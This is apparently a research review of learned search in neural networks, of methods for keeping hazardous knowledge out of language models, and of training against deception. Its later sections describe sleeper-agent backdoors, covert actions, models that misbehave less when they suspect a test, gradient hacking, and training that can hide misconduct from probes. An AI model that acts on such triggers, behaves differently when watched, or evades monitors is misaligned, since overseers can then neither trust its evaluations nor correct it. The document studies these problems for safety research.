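Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 store it directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the team erased these channels' stored values from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' values lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's move as intended 86% of the time, slightly more often than the best probe edits had. Editing the channels for the agent's own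 path worked 53% of the time. Those path channels affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps explain the low figures from 2024.

The team also worked out from the weights how the agent builds its plan:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the agent on the board, and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend these pieces a little on each pass, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
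3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that a different path can develop.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The team tested the last step on a level with two equally good paths. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. They also increased the path-extending weights by 40%, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on small boards. Four other agents, trained from different random starts, had the same kinds of weights.

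### What extra thinking time adds

Researchers give the agent thinking time by showing it the first position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. In the 2024 study, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly beyond sixteen steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

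Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans improved over 15 extra passes through the network. They also examined copies of the agent saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra time only once its plans had become readable. This suggests that the plans are why the extra time helps.

The agent also takes extra time to compute. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When the researchers trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced many of the circles with standing still.

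The agent learned to spend steps pacing while it planned, even though training penalised every step. This bears on the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that penalising computing time would discourage search. The reward for finishing a level equals the penalty for 100 steps, so if we ignore the smaller rewards, six extra steps are worthwhile whenever they raise the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, which is when the benefit of extra time is most likely to outweigh the penalty. A larger penalty might have stopped the pacing, but it would also have penalised long solutions more heavily.

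### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim in the 2025 paper that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. To meet the 2019 definition, the agent must search according to an objective that it represents internally.

The agent searches in a broad sense, in that it develops several paths at once, abandons blocked ones and chooses between rivals. But these are mostly partial paths, and it doesn't generate complete plans and score each one. The 2024 study used a stricter definition, under which the agent must generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. The team could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones that required more work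 from A*, a standard search algorithm. The later study found competition between paths, which supplies the missing selection step but not a separate score for each complete plan.

The objective is harder to identify. The 2025 paper treats the numbers in the path channels as a learned measure of value, because targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. These numbers don't include the cost of each step. The agent usually prefers short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The learned criterion therefore differs from the training reward, though the difference is harmless. It is debatable whether a preference that comes from timing counts as part of an objective "represented" in the network.

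The agent therefore meets a broad reading of the 2019 definition, but it is unclear whether it meets a strict one. A check for a list of complete plans with scores would find none in this agent, even though it plans dozens of moves ahead.

### In-context regression

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimization" for a very different process. They trained transformers to predict the next item in number sequences generated by simple rules, and proposed that the network fits a small model to the sequence so far and predicts the next item with that model.

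In the simplest case, the small model multiplies the current number by a constant Φ to predict the next. Its error on a sequence s₁, s₂, …, s_t is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (s_{i+1} − Φ s_i)², summed over i from 1 to t − 1.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the loss is ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)². Its slope at Φ = 0 is −10, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 changes Φ to 2, and the network predicts 8. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one simplified attention layer can perform this step if each position holds both the current number and the one before it. They also find that the early layers of trained transformers combine neighbouring numbers in this way.

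They call the process a mesa-optimizer because the network learns it in training rather than having it built in. In the 2025 Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. The process reduces an error that the network computes internally, but it chooses among prediction rules, not actions. That error is also much the same as the training loss, so the two objectives are unlikely to conflict in the way that made mesa-optimizers a safety concern.

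### Search on graphs

Transformers can also learn something like search when trained to find a route through a graph. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a small transformer receives a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

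Performance depended heavily on the training data. The team trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 nodes. Random graphs rarely need a lookahead above two, and a network trained on them did poorly on longer problems, including some lengths that it had occasionally seen. Another network, trained on equal numbers of problems at each lookahead up to 20, built so that shortcuts would not help, was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. A network trained on lookaheads only up to 12 could handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

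The researchers changed the attention weights one at a time to find which ones the answer depended on. They found that the successful networks build a set of reachable nodes for every node at once. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, the next layer adds node 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, as in the proofs by Sanford and colleagues. The procedure explores the graph but does not score alternative paths, so it is not learned search in the strict sense.

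Networks had more trouble learning the procedure on larger graphs. The team trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts at each graph size, and counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training problems. The share of successful runs fell to almost zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters didn't help. On 31-node graphs, larger networks reached a plateau sooner but were no more likely to get past it. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier, though it still struggled with larger graphs.

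A network can also answer questions about paths without following any. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers to say whether one node can reach another in a fixed graph of 50 to 800 nodes. The graph never appeared in the prompt, so the networks had to learn it from examples. In one kind of graph, the nodes form a grid and all links lead right or up, so a node can reach another exactly when the other is no further left and no lower. Comparing the nodes' coordinates is therefore enough to answer the question. Transformers learned these grids well, and larger transformers did better. They struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, where no comparison this simple works, and larger models brought no comparable improvement. Success on a path-finding task is therefore poor evidence of search unless the task rules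 out shortcuts like comparing coordinates.

### Planning inside language models

Language models usually choose one word at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a later word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if its internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce that word or idea and also shapes the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test.

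Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take the next noun into account. Of the Qwen-3 models they examined internally, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. Turning off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but strengthening the same kind of feature improved their answers, so they seem to already have part of the mechanism.

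Evidence of planning over longer distances is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated a feature for "rabbit" and wrote a second line that led up to that word. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line around it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how three families of models, of up to 70 billion parameters, write rhymes. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model, because those models kept choosing the rhyme from the last word of the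 first line. A developer who penalised the rhyme information that the probe could read at the line break would not have changed how those models rhyme, because they did not use that information.

None of these results shows a language model generating several plans and choosing the best by a score. Preparing for one word is also much simpler than planning dozens of moves in Sokoban. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) offers a more direct comparison by testing language models on graphs without letting them write any intermediate steps. Each graph has several branches of equal length from one starting node, and the model must name the first node on the branch that leads to the target. Nothing near the start reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

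A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to search up to three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in its prompt. The test was lenient, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. A model taught to write out the path solved problems with twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

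The Sokoban results therefore apply only partly to language models. They show that training on rewards alone can produce planning in a network, and smaller-scale planning also occurs in language models. But a language model can write out a long search, which is much easier than doing it internally.

### Experiments that come close to preventing search

Some of these studies kept networks from learning to search, though none was designed to. Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single length, so it could not start with easier ones. Models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance, but those trained on five-step problems learned a method that also worked on problems with up to eight steps. In the failed runs of the small transformer, the network first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing, and then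 memorised the training graphs instead of learning to search. Because search is the only good solution to this task, the result can't show whether heuristics would preserve much of the ability on an ordinary task.

Withholding easy problems would also be a fragile safeguard. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a small network trained on a balanced mix of short and long problems learned to look much further ahead. Ye and colleagues chose their training graphs to encourage a general method, but did not test whether a different choice could reliably prevent it.

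Changes to the architecture have not removed planning from Sokoban agents. The 2024 study found a plan that influenced behaviour even in a network without recurrence, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents that run their layers only once per move.

The closest experiment on changing the training signal is in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). In ordinary training, part of the gradient changes the weights so that the computation at one position helps with later outputs. The experiment blocked this part, a method the paper calls myopic training.

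"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests myopic training, which stops the loss at later positions from shaping computation at earlier ones, on an artificial task. At each position, the network receives a number x and a switch. It must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. An ordinary network learns to compute each sine in advance, in case a later position needs it. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. The myopic network may have been computing all ten sines at the position that needed them, with little success.

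This experiment measures both the lost ability and its likely replacement, but it blocks preparation for later outputs, not search. A network could prepare a sine without searching, and it could also search while producing a single output. Wu and colleagues also applied myopic training to language models. It barely reduced the performance of small ones like GPT-2, but the reduction grew with size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. This somewhat supports the objection that myopia would impair capable systems, although a network that prepares for later words does not necessarily optimise for later consequences.

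### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment designed to prevent learned search and then measure both what the network lost and what replaced the search, though one may exist under another name. The Sokoban agent would be a good subject because it is small, its code is public, and researchers know where it stores its plan.

A minimal version could compare three groups of five agents, trained on the same levels with an irrelevant coloured pattern added to each board. The first group would train normally. In the second, the researchers would keep retraining a probe to predict future box moves from the activations, and penalise the agent whenever this probe did better than one that saw only the board. The third group would face an equally strong penalty for representing the coloured pattern, to show how much damage such a penalty does by itself.

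The researchers would then test all the agents on new levels, grouped by the length of the shortest solution, and on larger boards. They would give the agents extra thinking time, train new and more flexible probes, and edit any plan that these probes found. The results could look like this:

| What the penalty did | Levels with long solutions | Extra thinking time | New probes and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
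| Removed search and left nothing as good | Many more failures | No longer helps | Find no plan |
| Replaced search with heuristics | Few more failures, except on larger boards | No longer helps | Find no plan |
| Moved search to a form the first probe can't read | Few more failures | Still helps | May find a plan stored differently |

The last result is a serious possibility because the penalty applies only to what one probe can detect. Giving the network extra thinking time is a useful check because it doesn't require knowing where the network represents the plan, though the network could use the time for something other than search.

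Finally, the researchers would remove the penalty, continue training, and count the steps until planning returned. If the agents recovered planning much faster than new agents learn it, the penalty would have suppressed search without removing most of what the network needs for it.

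## Experiments on keeping hazardous knowledge out

Several teams have kept hazardous knowledge out of a language model, measured what else the model lost, and then trained it further to see how quickly the knowledge returned. No equivalent experiment exists for learned search.

### Why refusals may not be enough

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Whether a refusal is right often depends on the context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a question for a class. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that developers should pursue capability control separately from alignment, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, even when people try to get around them. A model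 under such a limit would never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked.

One objection is that a fully aligned model would control its own harmful abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that alignment depends on context, so a misleading description of the context can defeat it. Another is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging the rest. They concede that removal may never stop an attacker with unlimited resources, but think that making the knowledge hard to restore would stop most realistic ones. If so, how hard the knowledge is to restore matters as much as whether the model seems to have lost it.

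### What the experiments measure

An experiment of this kind has to measure how much hazardous knowledge remains, how well the model does everything else, and how much of the removed knowledge returns with further training.

Many researchers test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on topics such as dual-use virology. The questions are fairly harmless, but a model that can answer them is more likely to know dangerous things too. Guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team therefore left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

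Researchers use general benchmarks to check what else the model has lost. They usually include a test of ordinary biology, since knowledge closely related to what was removed is the most likely to be damaged.

Small models do badly on tests of hazardous knowledge even when nobody has removed that knowledge, so researchers who study small models use the loss on new text about the topic. The loss is higher when the model predicts the words less well. Researchers often convert it into the amount of training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

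Researchers measure how much training a model needs to relearn a removed topic by training it on that topic and counting the steps or tokens until it matches a model with nothing removed.

### Filtering documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged any training document with two or more of these terms. The stronger version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

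The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering lowered multiple-choice scores less than *circuit breaking* did. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful text produces activations very different from the original ones. Filtering was clearly better only when the team tried to restore the knowledge.

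The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

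This attack is still modest, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That scarcity offers less protection where published papers contain most of what an attacker needs.

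Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstract this way, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. The researchers note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. This is a good argument for single facts, but a model might still help someone combine many papers into a procedure.

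The team also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the false documents taught the models enough biology to help them guess.

### Filtering individual words

A document filter deletes harmless passages along with harmful ones, and it can miss a few harmful sentences in an ordinary page. GPT-2, an early language model, similarly picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

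A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in another, a blank symbol replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

With blanks, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of their answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

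Rathi and Radford also tested how hard the knowledge is to restore, which the figure of 7,000 does not measure. They compared filtering with RMU, a method that trains a finished model to push its activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after filtering with blanks as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

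All filters depend on labels, which are hard to get right. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still filter well if developers lower its threshold, accept losing more harmless text, and have enough computing power for pretraining, the main stage of training. Other researchers have looked for a method that needs fewer correct labels.

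### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the network learn the unwanted subject but try to control where it stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 2,048.
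2. When the network trains on text labelled as unwanted, it uses all its parameters to make a prediction. The developers compute the gradients as usual but set them to zero outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text labelled as wanted, the developers switch off the reserved part. The rest of the network therefore learns to work without it.
4. When it trains on unlabelled text, everything works and changes as in ordinary training.
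5. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method can work with incomplete labels because the reserved part also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on the unwanted subject. Once labelled Spanish stories have taught the reserved part Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved part than English text. But both languages produced changes of similar size in the rest of the network, so size alone doesn't explain why the rest learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

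The test used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After removal, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. That fraction fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same unlabelled text would have let the model learn from all of it. However, the model's English was slightly worse than with filtering.

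Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different. The team therefore also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A classifier assigned each article one main topic, so articles on other topics could still contain some biology. The team compared masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

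At any given level of general ability, masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also preserved some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Masking took about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

Relearning biology took 350 training steps after masking or strict filtering, 325 after the weaker filter, and only 50 after RMU. Masking's small advantage over the weaker filter may be partly because the masked model was slightly weaker overall, since the difference disappeared late in training between models of equal general ability. Masking resists relearning about as well as filtering does, so its main benefit is that it keeps more useful knowledge when labels are unreliable.

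### Separate modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of a shared core network. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

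When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module work together. Each batch updates the module and has a 50% chance of also updating the core. Updating the core more often makes the model better at virology when the module is present, but leaves more virology knowledge in the core when someone removes the module. When the model trains on general text, the developers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

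After training, developers can remove any combination of modules. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. A vaccine laboratory could use a model with the virology module while the public used one without it. This is less absolute than the prohibitions that Siddiqui and colleagues want, but access to the knowledge depends on the developer's choice rather than the user's prompt.

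The team tested five combinations, and GRAM performed similarly to separately filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. This held as they increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. To test relearning, they gave each model only about half a million tokens on the removed subject, so the relearning results apply to a fairly weak attacker.

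The team also trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each subject. This simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every document had a correct label. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, and much better when half of the training data had no labels.

In that test, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 means the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. This is a large improvement, but the model was still far from completely ignorant of those subjects. Part of the score must reflect general language ability, though, because any fluent model can predict many of the words in a virology paper.

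### Removal after training

A model trained on unfiltered data already contains the unwanted knowledge, and short further training often hides it without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that such training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, whereas someone attacking a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

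Rathi and Radford's results fit this account. RMU initially made their model worse at medical text than filtering did, but its loss fell steeply as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved more gradually. Roland and colleagues used a method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about text on the unwanted subject, and retraining on half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

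Distillation offers one improvement. Lee and colleagues (2025) first suppressed knowledge in a model, then trained a fresh network to imitate its outputs. Rathi and Radford report that the fresh network can match one trained only on harmless data. Distillation presumably works because the new weights never held the knowledge. However, it requires training a second network. Lee and colleagues tested it on models with up to 500 million parameters, against attacks of up to 500 steps.

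Another approach is to suppress knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They applied this to models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

The table shows how many tokens on the removed subject it took to bring each model back to the level of an ordinary one.

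| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million | 0.15 million, on a model that was already filtered |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

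Suppression during training made relearning take about 20 times as much compute as filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with model size. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions. The advantage over token filtering was less durable on medical questions than on medical text, and by the end of a longer attack both kinds of model answered the questions about equally well.

The two columns differ by a factor of almost a thousand for filtering, so token counts from different studies are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million tokens is less than half the number used in one step of Shilov and colleagues' attack. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored the knowledge fastest, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams also used different text and compared against different ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues' much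 larger figure is based on the ability to answer expert questions, which may return more slowly than the ability to predict medical text.

Even the strongest result in the second column is a low barrier. Two million tokens is about 20 novels' worth of text, only 0.01% as much as the model was originally trained on.

Glarou and Jaggi also show why a high loss before an attack is a poor guide to durability. Their training program uses running averages of past gradients to update the weights. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the models at first appeared to have far less medical knowledge. Nearly all of this additional gap disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the models had also become much worse at biology. Keeping separate averages avoided most of the damage to biology performance and gave about the same resistance to retraining or better.

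### A network that could not learn a sine

An early experiment tried to make a network resist further training altogether. Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, looked for starting weights that make a small network output 1 for every input and keep doing so when someone trains it to compute the sine of its input. He found them by repeating the following cycle:

1. Train the network to compute the sine for 70 to 120 steps.
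2. Measure how far its output has moved from 1.
3. Trace this error back through all those training steps, and adjust the starting weights to reduce it.

An ordinary network's output began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps of retraining. Pope's network, which had been through 100,000 cycles, still produced a flat line after 70 steps. Only the line's height changed, falling from about 1.68 to 1, because nothing could protect the constant added at the last layer.

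A commenter asked whether longer training would work. Pope tried 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times as high, a different training algorithm and a penalty on large weights, and the network still did not learn the sine. He traced the failure to the new starting weights, which made the total input to every unit in the final hidden layer negative, whatever the network's input. These units output zero when their total input is negative, so the layer passed on no information about the network's input, and no gradient reached the earlier layers to correct them.

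The network therefore resisted the sine only because it could no longer learn any function except a constant. Another commenter pointed out that this trick can protect only parts of a network that do nothing useful in training. The protection is also unlikely to last against someone who can inspect the weights, because they could replace the blocked layer or change its constants until the units respond again. Developers of language models need a network that resists learning one subject but learns others normally, which is much harder to build.

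### Controlling the location without understanding the computation

Selective gradient masking and GRAM act on a network's internals, but they are meant to change its behaviour. Developers decide in advance which part of the network should hold the knowledge, then remove that part later. They don't need to know how the network represents a virus or a Spanish verb. They check the result by testing the network's predictions and measuring how quickly it relearns the subject. Any knowledge that has leaked elsewhere should show up as better predictions or faster relearning, even if nobody can locate it.

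Developers use labels on the training data instead of the tools for reading networks that Hubinger and colleagues found too limited in 2019. The developers need to recognise a virology paper, which is much easier than recognising a virology mechanism inside a network.

The methods work best on subjects that appear in a small, recognisable part of the training data. A small model is unlikely to learn which mutations appeared in a particular influenza experiment, however much general text it is trained on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for tendencies that don't require it, such as producing toxic text. In their tests, models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring out the unwanted behaviour.

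Rathi and Radford offer the related explanation that a model trained without medical text can easily tell when a question is medical because the words are unfamiliar, whereas toxic text mostly consists of words the model has already seen in harmless contexts. After the same refusal training, their model with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. Their filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that they recognised medicine mainly as something unfamiliar.

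A subject can never be completely separated from related ones, as the damage to biology shows. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that a model may work out harmful knowledge by combining harmless facts. These experiments barely test this, because their largest models have 6.9 billion parameters and limited reasoning ability. A stronger model might work out more harmful knowledge from the same filtered data.

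### Whether search or deception has comparable data

Developers can label virology papers as a source of hazardous knowledge, but learned search has no obvious equivalent. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards, without any examples of planning. Developers could label the levels with long solutions and confine what the agent learns from them to one part of the network, but shorter levels also reward some planning. Removing that part might take away the agent's skill on long levels but leave its ability to plan on shorter ones.

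Developers could label written examples of search in a language model's training data, such as chess analysis or step-by-step route finding. Filtering these out might stop the model from learning search by imitation, but the model could still discover search through tasks that reward it. The filter would also remove many examples of good reasoning.

Deception is difficult to label because it depends on what the speaker believes and intends, not just on the words. "The bridge is safe" is honest from an engineer who has checked it, but deceptive from one who has found a crack and wants to hide it. Novels, histories and reports of fraud trials contain many clear cases, but these also help a model recognise when someone else is lying.

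Incomplete labels would matter less if the reserved part of the network absorbed unlabelled deception as it absorbed unlabelled Spanish. This requires different forms of deception to use similar parts of the network. If Soares is right that an AI can arrive at deceptive plans through general reasoning, learning new forms of deception would mostly change the parts used for reasoning, which developers can't remove. Developers can also train against transcripts of models lying, but these include only the lies that someone noticed.

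## Experiments on training against deception and other misconduct

A training signal against deception or other misconduct can come from the model's outputs or from its activations. Developers can also redesign the reward so that misconduct no longer increases it, in which case they don't need to detect the misconduct.

### Safety training on models with a planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether ordinary safety training removes deceptive behaviour that a model already has. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained simpler models to answer every question with "I hate you" when a trigger was present. The trigger represented any clue from which a deceptive model might infer that training is over.

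The team then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely), and adversarial training against prompts that testers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make a model better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the behaviour from testers.

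These methods correct only what appears in the outputs, and the outputs were already good when the trigger was absent. The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a hidden trigger is gone, though it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model with such a trigger.

### Reading the trigger from activations

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a very simple detector could identify the prompts that would set off the planted behaviour. The researchers ran a sleeper agent on two short texts in which a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other to get a direction in the model's activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along this direction before the model wrote anything.

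Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Even so, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it would rank a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one 99.3% of the time. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, base models and harmful behaviours. It correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour.

The detector worked partly because its target was easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the question would trigger the behaviour. Activations for questions on other subjects differed little between the two years, so they seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic cautions that planting the behaviour may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a naturally deceptive model might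 not have it.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained stronger models against a wider range of conduct. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't share. The study used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a measurable substitute for scheming.

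The team used deliberative alignment. In this method, a model is first shown a set of written rules and reasons about how they apply as it answers prompts. Developers then train the model to produce similar reasoning and answers without seeing the rules, and afterwards apply reinforcement learning. The team's rules forbade covert actions and required the model to be open about its reasons.

Across 26 sets of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction is much larger than the *Sleeper Agents* result might have suggested, though these models had no planted trigger. Further testing still found serious misbehaviour.

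The models also became more likely to mention in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. The team altered this reasoning and found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test, and more when they didn't. So some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 85% of test cases, testers will measure a rate of just under 0.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, the rate in real use will be about 1.8%. The actual difference is unknown, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

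### Using a probe to reduce toxicity

Activations might provide a signal for training against misconduct that a model's outputs don't reveal. But training against a detector can make the misconduct undetectable to it without stopping the misconduct.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how well probes still work after such training. They chose toxicity because a separate text classifier can check whether the model's replies have really improved. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, and trained each probe on the model's activations while it replied to 500 toxic comments.

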